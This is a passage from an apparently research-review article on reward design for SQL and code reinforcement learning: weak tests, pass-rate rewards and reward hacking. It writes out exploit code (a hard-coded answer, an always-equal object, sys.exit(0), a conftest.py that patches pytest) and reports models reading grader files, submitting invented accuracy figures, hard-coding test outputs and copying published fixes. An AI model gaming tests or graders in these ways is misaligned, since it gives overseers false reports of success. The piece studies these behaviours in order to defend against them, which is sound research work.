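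The paper calls 32.8% a false-positive rate, but it is the share of rewarded queries that are wrong, whereas the FPR in *J* is the share of wrong queries that earn reward. If the check rejects no correct queries, 32.8% corresponds to an FPR of 33% when 60% of all queries earn reward, and 75% when 90% do. The 32.8% is also much higher than the 8–15% that Rai and colleagues found by running accepted queries on extra databases. This may be because VeriEQL also counts differences that appear only on databases nobody would have in practice.

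The new reward, ReViSQL-BIRD, starts from a score that uses VeriEQL as a second check:

$$\rho = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the rows do not match} \\ 0.8 & \text{if they match but VeriEQL finds a difference} \\ 1 & \text{if they match and VeriEQL finds none or cannot decide} \end{cases}$$

The deduction is small because VeriEQL does not support some SQL features and can fail. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the deduction has no effect in a group that contains only failures and queries scoring 0.8. It matters more once most queries match. If 12 of 16 queries score 1 and the other four score 0.8, those four get an advantage of −1.73.

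The reward also subtracts 0.1 for each broken rule about using the supplied notes. The model has to turn each note into a requirement and check that its query meets them all before it answers. This is meant to prevent mistakes such as defining "sodium-free" as less than 5 when the note defines it as 0. Ignored notes accounted for 8 of 33 failures on a validation set before the change and 1 of 23 afterwards.

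Zhu, Choi and colleagues then trained Kimi-K2.6 in several ways. The table shows its accuracy with a single answer per question. The first three rows are calculated from the differences they report, so they may be off by a tenth of a point.

| Training data | Reward | Only reference queries corrected | Questions and notes corrected too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Original BIRD | ReViSQL-BIRD | 74.4% | 80.0% |
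| BIRD-Platinum | Execution match | 88.6% | 90.0% |
| BIRD-Platinum | ReViSQL-BIRD | 91.4% | 93.8% |

Clean data improved accuracy far more than the new reward did. Switching to clean data added 17.1 and 13.9 points on the two test sets when both runs used the new reward, while switching to the new reward added 2.8 and 3.8 points when both runs used clean data. Training on the original data left the model worse than no training at all. The new reward still removed between a quarter and two-fifths of the errors that remained with clean data. These runs can't separate the effect of VeriEQL from that of the rules about notes, because the new reward added both at once.

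Some of the gain from clean data may come from learning the annotators' conventions, such as how to handle ties and missing values, because the test sets include some corrections by the same research group. But the gains on Spider 2, which has different annotators, suggest that learning these conventions doesn't explain all of the improvement.

When the model wrote 16 queries per question and chose the most common result, it reached 93.0% and 94.2%. Zhu, Choi and colleagues call this human-level, but the human score of 92.96% comes from BIRD's separate test set, so people and the model answered different questions. In 69% of the remaining failures, the model had interpreted an ambiguous question in a valid way that differed from the annotators' interpretation. A stricter equivalence check would not fix these failures.

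## What does a model learn from unit tests that accept wrong programs?

Unit tests share the weakness of a SQL reward that uses a single database, because a program can lose reward only on inputs that the tests contain. Consider an exercise that asks for the median of a list. If the list has an odd number of values, the median is the middle one after sorting. If it has an even number, the median is the average of the middle two. This function handles only the first case:

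```python
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]
```

A function meant to compute the median might be correct for lists of odd length but return 3 instead of 2.5 for [1, 2, 3, 4]. If the tests contain only lists of odd length, the function passes, however many there are. Code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests execute, doesn't reveal the error either, because a single list of odd length executes the whole function.

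The usual all-or-nothing reward is given only when a program passes every test. A common alternative, the pass-rate reward, equals the fraction of tests passed. The table compares the two rewards on a weak test suite containing the lists [3, 1, 2], [5] and [9, 1, 4, 7, 2], and on a stronger suite that adds [1, 2, 3, 4] and [8, 2].

| Program | Weak suite, all-or-nothing | Weak suite, pass rate | Stronger suite, all-or-nothing | Stronger suite, pass rate |
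|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorts, always takes one middle value (above) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sorts, always averages two values | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Takes the middle value without sorting | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.4 |

(The third program passes on [5] because index −1 in Python means the last element, so it averages 5 with itself.)

On the weak suite, both rewards give the one-line function full credit, so partial credit does not make up for a missing test. The pass rate also depends on which tests the suite contains. The second and third programs each handle one of the two cases, but the weak suite gives them pass rates of 1 and 0.33. A program that forgets to sort even scores higher on this suite than one that always averages.

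### Finding the missing tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, showed how much a small test suite can overstate a model's ability to write correct code. Their system, EvalPlus, adds tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 Python exercises with an average of 9.6 tests each. It had ChatGPT write about 30 new inputs per exercise, then generated more by making small changes to them, such as adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. This raised the average to 764 tests per exercise.

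GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% on the original tests to 76.2% on the larger suite, so about one in seven of the programs that had counted as correct failed the larger suite. One of ChatGPT's programs was supposed to return the common elements of two lists in sorted order. It passed the original tests even though it converted the sorted result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The larger suite also changed the ranking of models. ChatGPT fell from 73.2% to 63.4%, while two open models fell from 73.2% to 64.6% and from 71.3% to 67.1%, which put both ahead of it.

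Most of the 764 tests were unnecessary. Liu and colleagues selected small subsets in several ways and compared GPT-4's results on each subset with its results on the full suite.

| Tests used | Average number of tests | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Original, plus tests that execute every branch of the reference | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Original, plus tests that catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
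| Full suite | 764.1 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests chosen to catch known mistakes reproduced most of the drop, while tests chosen by code coverage reproduced little of it. This suggests building a reward by collecting wrong programs and writing tests that catch them, much as the distilled databases for SQL targeted wrong variants of the reference query.

In programming competitions, a program can also be wrong because it takes too long, even if its answers are correct. Suppose the task is to add up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A program that walks each path separately is fast on random trees, because they are shallow. It is very slow on a tree that is one long chain, but a random generator will almost never produce one.

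*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) deliberately generates inputs of this sort. A language model writes ten small inputs directly, then writes programs that generate larger ones. Some of these generators draw random values from the allowed range. If the answer is a category such as yes or no, separate generators target each category so the tests don't all have the same answer. The model also describes flawed solutions, identifies when they would fail, and writes generators for those cases. Human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and the pipeline keeps tests only if two of these solutions largely agree.

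He and colleagues checked the tests' verdicts against those of the official competition judges. The table shows the results for programs written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its first and last columns average over four difficulty levels. CodeContests and TACO are older datasets with automatically generated tests.

| Tests | Accepted programs that are correct | The same, hardest problems | Correct programs accepted |
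|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| HardTestGen, directly written inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| Adding random and per-category generators | 64.7% | 47.7% | 92.0% |
| Adding inputs aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

The targeted inputs make a large difference and reject very few additional correct programs. But even with the best suite, 44% of the accepted programs on the hardest problems are wrong.

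He et al. then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with their own, stronger tests. On 105 unseen problems, the starting model succeeded on 38.5% of single attempts. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0%, while training with the stronger tests raised it to 39.4%. The chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 57.1% with TACO's tests and to 64.8% with the stronger tests.

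This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it compares only one run of each kind and the single-attempt difference is fewer than three problems. TACO's tests also reject about a fifth of correct programs, so some of the gain may come from rewarding more correct programs rather than fewer wrong ones.

### Paying for the fraction of tests passed

Stronger tests make an all-or-nothing reward sparser. This makes a pass-rate reward more attractive, because it can still give different scores to programs that all fail. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards on about 3,500 problems. Each training step used 64 problems with 16 programs per problem, and each run lasted 768 steps.

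The table gives average scores on unseen problems. RLOO is similar to GRPO, but it compares each output's reward with the average reward of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Model and method | One attempt: all-or-nothing | One attempt: pass rate | Best of 16: all-or-nothing | Best of 16: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
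| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward did not reliably improve results on single attempts, and results were about two points worse in every comparison that allowed 16 attempts. Under GRPO, the first model learned faster with this reward early on, but the lead disappeared. The early lead was smaller under RLOO, and Li and colleagues attribute the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That explanation fits the arithmetic for SQL, where the same division turned a bonus of 0.1 into a full-sized advantage.

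Two refinements didn't help either. Giving harder tests more weight produced 40.4% with one attempt and 55.3% with 16. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward after that produced 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

Among groups with unequal rewards, 77.5% contained at least three different values, so a lack of variation in the rewards wasn't the problem. To see what the model learned from these rewards, Li and colleagues took 392 problems on which no sampled program had passed every test. They made one small update with the pass-rate reward and measured whether a known correct solution became more probable. Its probability barely rose, because programs in the same group pushed it in opposite directions and the effects largely cancelled out.

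In one example problem, a program must compute, for every cell in a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A brute-force program multiplies the whole grid into one enormous number and then divides by each cell. It passes 84% of the tests before it starts exceeding the time limit. No small correction will make it fast enough, but it can still receive a higher reward than a program that has the right approach and one bug.

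Li and colleagues asked another model, DeepSeek-R1, to sort the failed programs into those that a small fix could repair and those that took the wrong approach. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds, and on 36.5% of these 318, at least one program with the wrong approach scored higher than every repairable one. On 57.4% of all 392 problems, the update made at least one program with the wrong approach more likely and at least one repairable program less likely.

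These percentages depend on a debatable rule. The model compared each program with a single reference solution and treated programs with a different core algorithm as on the wrong track, though some problems have several good algorithms. The training results don't depend on this rule, so they are the stronger reason to be sceptical of pass-rate rewards.

### Three tests against a hundred

None of these results isolates the effect of rewarding wrong programs. Zhang designed the MBPP experiment described earlier to do so, after an audit had found faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym but had not trained on them. The main model was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. One arm of the experiment based its reward on the three or so original tests per exercise, and the other on the hundred or so extra ones. Each arm ran for 400 steps with the same five seeds.

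Zhang then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. The paper labels results confirmatory if their questions were registered before the relevant data existed, and exploratory if the analyses were chosen after seeing the data. Some of the most striking numbers are exploratory.

The main confirmatory question was whether the weak tests would lower the model's score by more than 1.5 points on unseen exercises, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The arm trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher than the arm trained on the weak tests, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on that difference was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold. The upper bound was also below 1.5 points in the other two model families.

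However, a margin of 1.5 points is generous when training itself raised scores by only about two points overall (2.3 to 2.9 on the MBPP exercises and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+). A loss of 0.75 points is still consistent with the data, and it would be more than a third of that gain.

In an exploratory result, the arm with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more training reward, almost entirely because of more lenient scoring. According to the paper's figures, 50.0% of that arm's attempts passed both suites and another 8.8% passed only the original tests, so 58.8% earned reward, compared with 50.4% in the other arm. By the stricter standard, the two arms did about equally well even during training.

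The 8.8% of programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones are best called disputed, because the extra tests can also be wrong. They make up 15% of the programs that earned reward. An audit that took little compute predicted which exercises would produce them. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. The ranking of exercises by this share had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by disputed reward during training, or 0.79 after controlling for difficulty.

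| Result | Status | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the audit and disputed reward | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Increase in disputed share on exercises the audit flagged | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Disputed programs confirmed as wrong | Exploratory | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% |
| Advantage of the extra tests on unseen exercises with weak original tests | Exploratory | +1.60 points | −1.39 points | Positive, but uncertain |

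On the 77 flagged exercises, 45.9% of the Qwen model's rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. This makes the audit useful for deciding which tests to inspect. The 18 exercises with the most disputed programs accounted for about half of all disputed programs. The audit predicts disagreement between two test suites, but it can't identify which suite is at fault.

The extra tests were at fault surprisingly often. One exercise is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution has a bug, so the tests expect 0 for "Aaa" when the correct answer is 1, and 48 of the exercise's 102 extra tests expect similar wrong answers. Another exercise is to check whether the brackets in an expression balance. Many programs failed it only because of a test with an empty string, a case the instructions don't mention.

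Discoveries like these lowered the share of disputed programs that counted as wrong from 68.84% under the first approved set of rules to 59.91%, and finally to 47.57% (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Each revision could only reduce the number of programs counted as wrong, which weakened the paper's more dramatic claim. The final figure means that about 7% of all rewarded programs were confirmed as wrong. The Llama figure in the table is less reliable because its audit was less thorough and some of its failures were code with invalid syntax.

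The last row of the table is the most direct sign of harm, but the result isn't consistent across models. On unseen exercises with weak original tests, the Qwen model did better on all five seeds after training on the extra tests. But five exercises accounted for 60% of the difference, and the DeepSeek model showed the reverse.

### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Zhang considers two explanations for the wrong programs that earned reward. Under selection, the base model already makes these errors and the weak tests accept them. Under learned exploitation, training makes the model increasingly good at producing errors that the tests miss. Zhang favours selection, but offers this as an exploratory interpretation.

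Disputed programs did not clearly rise as a share of rewarded programs during training. For the Qwen model, they made up 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. The share was flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. The model also did not settle on one successful trick, since all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different on the exercise where wrong programs were most persistently rewarded. A search of the disputed programs from all three model families found no sign of deliberate hacks.

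Zhang then preregistered a longer test, with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models and three seeds per arm. This time the measure was how often every rewarded program in a group was disputed. That rate didn't rise in either model family. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the test could easily have missed a rise of four points over the whole run.

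The flat share of disputed programs among passing programs is evidence against a growing preference for wrong programs, but training may still reinforce them. The weak tests give the same reward to correct programs and to wrong programs that pass, so training can make both more common without changing the ratio between them. Because the pass rate rose during training, a constant share means that disputed programs became somewhat more common among all attempts. In the longer Llama runs, one estimate of this increase was about 0.16 points per 100 steps.

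The untrained models provide more direct evidence. Zhang picked 11 exercises that kept rewarding disputed programs and that each had a characteristic wrong output, then sampled new programs from the three base models. On nine of the 11 exercises, that output was at least as common among the base models' disputed programs as among those from the trained models. On the other two, it was less common before training. In one case, its share was 50% before training and 94.5% after.

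This comparison has two problems. First, it includes only programs that pass one suite and fail the other, and on some exercises there may be only one likely way to do that. It therefore shows that the error existed before training, but not that its frequency stayed the same. Second, on at least five of the 11 exercises, including the two about capital letters and brackets, the audit had attributed most of the Qwen model's failures to something other than wrong code, such as faulty tests or time limits. Without those five, the pattern still holds on five of the remaining six exercises, though this is a small sample.

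Selection also helps explain why the stricter tests gained so little. On some exercises, every program from the base model that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. Among the groups on these exercises that received unequal rewards from the original tests, only 14.9% contained a program that passed both suites. In most of the other groups, the stricter tests would have rewarded no programs, so GRPO would have stopped reinforcing the programs that passed only the original tests but would have had nothing better to reinforce. The strict SQL reward had the same problem on hard prompts.

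These results come from models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained very briefly on exercises that take a few lines of Python. The paper's counts imply 16 programs per step, or about 6,400 in a 400-step run, with roughly three passes through the exercises. Each of Li and colleagues' runs sampled more than 100 times as many programs. The 800-step runs reused the same 250 exercises, so they don't show what happens on longer or harder tasks.

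The answer could plausibly differ on harder tasks. In Zhang's main experiment, only about 7% of the programs that earned reward were confirmed as wrong. On the hardest competition problems that He and colleagues checked, 82% of the 7-billion-parameter model's programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong, so training with those tests would give correct programs only a small share of the reward.

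## What happens when the model can reach the tests or the answers?

A stronger test suite rejects more wrong programs, but only if the model can't bypass it. If the model can read the tests, change them or control the process that runs them, it may earn full reward without solving the task.

### How the exploits work

Suppose the task is again to write a function that returns the median of a list. The scoring script imports the model's file and runs one line, which stops the script with an error if the condition is false:

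```python
assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
```

Each of these three files passes without computing a median:

```python
# File 1: hard-codes the answer to the visible test
def median(xs):
    return 2.5

# File 2: returns an object that counts as equal to anything
class AlwaysEqual:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def median(xs):
    return AlwaysEqual()

# File 3: ends the process before the test runs
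import sys
sys.exit(0)
```

The first file works because the model can see the test. The second works because Python lets an object define what "equal" means, and the scoring script uses the model's definition. Importing the third file ends the scoring script with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, so a grader that checks only the exit code records a pass.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes coding environments deliberately left open to the second and third exploits. The environments also allow a related one, in which the model adds a conftest.py file. The testing tool pytest loads this file automatically, and its code changes each recorded outcome to "passed". A read-only test file would not stop any of these three exploits, because none of them edits that file.

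The fix is to run the model's program in one process and score its output in another. The scoring process sends inputs, receives plain numbers or text, and compares them with expected outputs that the program never sees. A program that exits early then returns no answer and fails, and the program can't pass its own definition of equality to the scorer.

When a task rewards speed, a model can also manipulate the timing. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives an example of a model reasoning that it could improve the reported speed-up by changing the number of iterations, without making the code much faster. The benchmark's grader runs and times the program itself and ignores any timing the model reports.

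| Exploit | Design decision that allows it | Design decision that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding test answers | The model sees the cases used for scoring | Hidden tests with fresh inputs |
| Editing the test function | The model can write to the test file | Read-only tests, or a clean copy restored before scoring |
| Redefining equality or patching the test report | The model's code runs inside the scoring process | A separate scoring process that compares plain data |
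| Exiting with a success code | The grader treats exit code 0 as a pass | A scoring process that requires an answer to every test |
| Tampering with a timer | The model can change the timing script or report its own time | A grader that times the program outside the model's reach |
| Copying the published fix | The project history contains later changes, or the network is open | A history cut off before the fix, and no network |

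### How much isolation helps

Thaman tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. In the ordinary environment, the grading scripts and some metadata are in the same workspace as the task, a setup Thaman describes as common in public benchmarks.

Finding the matching request IDs in a 50-megabyte log, one of the tasks, takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two calls. On another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and found that the script never loaded the trained model. DeepSeek-R1-Zero then submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

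| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Random file names or codes that must carry through the task | 5.2% |
| Checks on each intermediate step | 4.4% |
| Metadata and answer files removed | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the sandbox, strict output format, protected files | 3.8% |
| All four changes | 0.8% |

(The 13 models' headline rates average only 4.6%, so the 6.5% presumably covers a different mix of runs.)

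Task success was 83.2% before the four changes and 82.8% after, so the models could usually complete the tasks without reward hacking. This is good evidence for isolating the evaluator, but the models were already trained, and none had trained in the hardened environment. Further training could reward exploiting any loopholes that remained, and Thaman expects hardening to help less as models get better at finding subtle ones.

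### When the fix is already public

Isolation is harder when the answer is on the internet, as it is for the repository tasks in *The Verification Horizon*. Before training, the Qwen Team removed later commits from each project's history and turned off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the model's logs still found many attempts to take shortcuts.

| Behaviour in the log | Share of attempts | Pass rate (59.99% over all attempts) |
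|---|---|---|
| Tailoring the patch to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Searching the project history for the fix | 21.11% | 56.55% |
| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Looking online for information about the fix | 7.03% | 61.69% |
| Retrieving an actual solution, such as the original patch | 4.32% | 72.34% |
| Changing the tests or expected outputs | 3.69% | 47.29% |

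Retrieving a solution was rare but had the highest pass rate. The Qwen Team takes the low pass rates for tampering as a sign that the hardened environment had removed most of the advantage of tampering. That may be right, but the pass rates could also be low because the model tampered mainly when it was stuck, even if tampering helped.

Some tasks need a network connection, so the Qwen Team added a monitor that searches each log for known shortcuts and penalises attempts that use them. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model looks for new shortcuts and adds them to the monitor's list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

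| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary pass rate, the sum of the first two rows, fell by 7.7 points while the clean rate rose by 20.3. Anyone comparing the two models by ordinary pass rate would have chosen the one that relied on shortcuts. The training curves also show that, without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while the clean rate dropped sharply late in training.

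The 20-point gain probably overstates the improvement in ability. The model trained without the monitor might have fixed some bugs itself if it hadn't looked up the answers, but its clean rate counts all of those bugs as failures. The same monitor supplied both the training penalty and the final score, so any shortcut it fails to recognise counts as clean.

### Hidden tests and longer programs

Hidden tests can reveal that a program fits only the visible tests, but they can't correct it if the visible tests still guide the work. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures this as a gap, the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. Each of its 30 tasks asks for a whole program, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine features that the specification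 already requires.

In their experiments, coding agents revise a program over many steps, and a search procedure uses the visible score to decide which versions to develop or keep. This involves no reinforcement learning, but selecting versions by score can favour an exploit just as training can.

The clearest example is a C compiler written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An early version was a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Codex later ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The resulting program only looked up its input in this table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler.

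Large gaps were more common on longer programs. The 90th percentile of the gap (the level that a tenth of runs exceed) rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The paper's abstract gives 28 points and omits that the figure is for the 90th percentile. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Length alone predicts the gap poorly, with an R² of 0.21.

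Part of the trend may come from the long tasks having fewer visible tests per line. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or about ten per thousand lines, while the long ones average 54 for 45,600, or about one per thousand.

Most of the gap also doesn't come from deliberate exploits, which were rare in the programs Zhao and colleagues inspected. A more common fault was features that worked separately but not together. One SQL database handled joins, grouping and filtering correctly in isolation and passed every visible test, but passed only 35% of the hidden tests that combined them. This is closer to a lucky pass than to an exploit, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking".

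Better tests should reduce lucky passes, and in some cases they did. Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the SQL task from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, however, richer visible tests increased the gap by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such tests help when the agent can already do the work and lacks only the signal.

### Why some training runs never find the exploit

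Models don't always learn to exploit an open loophole. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a failed attempt to produce hacking on purpose. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems covering 26 types of exploit. Each type had a checker vulnerable to it, and each problem contained a hint. EleutherAI then tried many variations of training on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

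In one run, the gap between the weak and secure checkers grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks had passed by luck.

To see whether the models lacked the ability, EleutherAI fine-tuned several on worked examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%, even though it had found about as many as GPT-OSS when asked.

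Qwen 3 models can still learn to hack when trained on weak checks. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on LeetCode problems, which are interview-style programming exercises. They found that hacking could grow to at least half of all rollouts, even when the starting model rarely did it. Their environments contained two loopholes, compared with EleutherAI's 26, so an exploit that earned reward on one problem was more likely to work on the next. This may explain much of the difference in results.

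Other models also learned to hack more readily. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that GPT-OSS 120B and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 reliably learned to hack a variety of coding environments. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), all four base models, including Qwen models, learned to hack once the prompt or earlier training documents described the exploits.

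### How often the starting model produces it

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model samples. An exploit that appears in 1% of rollouts turns up at least once in 15% of groups of 16 rollouts and 47% of groups of 64. This fits Deng and colleagues' finding that more rollouts per prompt make hacking appear sooner. But some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach the halfway mark.

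Fine-tuning a model before reinforcement learning can accidentally raise its rate of hacking at the start of reinforcement learning. Khalifa and colleagues showed this with Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment in which the model can rewrite both the problem file and the test file. When they trained eight models with reinforcement learning without fine-tuning them first, only two learned to hack.

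Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini and ran the same reinforcement learning on them. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it occasionally rewrote the test. The researchers followed the common practice of keeping every solution that passed, so they also kept every successful hack. About 1.2% of the examples, fewer than 200, were hacks.

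Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B did not learn to hack from reinforcement learning alone, but after the fine-tuning, their hacking rates peaked at 80–90% during training. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked 96.3% of problems when it always chose the most likely next token.

When training was repeated with the hacks removed from the examples, this model's hacking stayed near zero and its true success rate reached about 78%. This is strong evidence that the hacks in the data caused the later collapse. Not every model was susceptible. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked, and the hacking rates of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%.

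The examples may also have determined which exploit the model used. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, the fine-tuned 7B model rewrote the test function to always return True. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had only reinforcement learning, changed the target to 175, which equals 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. Each model used its own method almost every time it hacked. But the models also differ in size, so the examples may not fully explain the difference.

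Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a smaller set of 2,000 examples. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19% with 5% hacks, and at roughly 45–52% with 10% or 20%. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% at every share, but took longer with fewer hacks.

They conclude that the share of hacks in the fine-tuning data matters, not the number, but when the total number of examples is fixed, the two rise together and their effects can't be separated. Comparing results across their experiments gives better evidence. Llama 3.2 3B hacked less than 20% of the time after fine-tuning on 15,600 examples that included nearly 200 hacks, but about 80% of the time after fine-tuning on 2,000 examples that included 100. The total amount of fine-tuning also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

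The exploits carried over to ordinary coding problems. Khalifa and colleagues showed the trained models up to three tests per problem and used GPT-5-nano to judge whether solutions that passed were exploits. On HumanEval, exploits rose from 4% of passing solutions before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final shares were 10–14%.

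The models now tended to hard-code visible answers instead of rewriting the test. In one problem, the task was to find the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. The visible tests used 3 and 7, both prime, so the model wrote a function that always returned 1. The prompt used the same two-file format as Countdown-Code, and the models were again told they would get reward only if the test passed, so the hacking transferred to new problems in a familiar setting. The percentages also exclude solutions that failed the visible tests, so they can rise if a model solves fewer problems legitimately.

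Reinforcement learning may make exploits more common in new settings. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9%. Both started from the same base model, but V3's later training focused on imitating examples, while R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. Thaman treats this as an association, because skipping the imitation stage could also explain R1-Zero's higher rate.

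The small V3 figures are also unreliable. The paper lists V3 rates of 0.4–0.8% in all four task families, but its stated sample sizes allow at most about 70 runs per model in each family, so a single exploit would give a rate of at least about 1.4%. The 13-point gap is too large for errors of this size to explain.

### Whether it pays more than honest work

The table lookups that Rai and colleagues planted in their SQL experiment nearly disappeared because the model's other attempts earned more. How an exploit fares therefore depends on the difficulty of the task. Suppose honest attempts on a prompt succeed with probability *p*, and a rare exploit earns the reward with probability *e*. In a large group under GRPO, the exploit's average advantage is

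$$A_{\text{exploit}} = \frac{e - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

| Honest success rate, *p* | Exploit always works, *e* = 1 | Exploit works 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.33 | −0.83 |
| 50% | +1.00 | +0.30 |
| 10% | +3.00 | +1.83 |

An exploit that always works is reinforced nine times as strongly on a problem the model solves 10% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time. An exploit that works 65% of the time, as the lookups did, earns less reward on average than trying to solve the problem when the problem is easy.

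Task difficulty also affects exploit rates without further training. Thaman made harder versions of each task that kept the same exploits available but raised the typical length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%, though the second increase is too small to be conclusive on its own.

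When Thaman linked tasks into chains, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first where the model couldn't check its own work. Longer chains also give a model more chances to use an exploit, but that would produce a gradual rise instead of a jump.

Early exploits may not look deliberate. In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and examined its reasoning at several stages. Early on, the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 successful exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass", compared with 16.7% of 192 later. More complicated types of exploit also tended to appear later. The model learned these exploits by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

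In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models that kept a memory between text games often needed several games to find an exploit, but almost always reused it afterwards. The memory carried the exploit over to later games, as weight updates do in training.

Some tasks are hard only because they are badly specified. In the Qwen Team's data, tasks that the model never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. On such tasks, a shortcut may be the only way to earn reward. Filtering out these tasks before training improved results on two of the three SWE-bench versions and left the third about the same.

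## Can formal specifications, altered tasks or a model judge replace tests?

A test suite checks only some inputs, but a proof checker can verify that a program meets a written specification on every input. Altering the task can reveal answers that fit only the original version, and a language model can judge whether an answer is right.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

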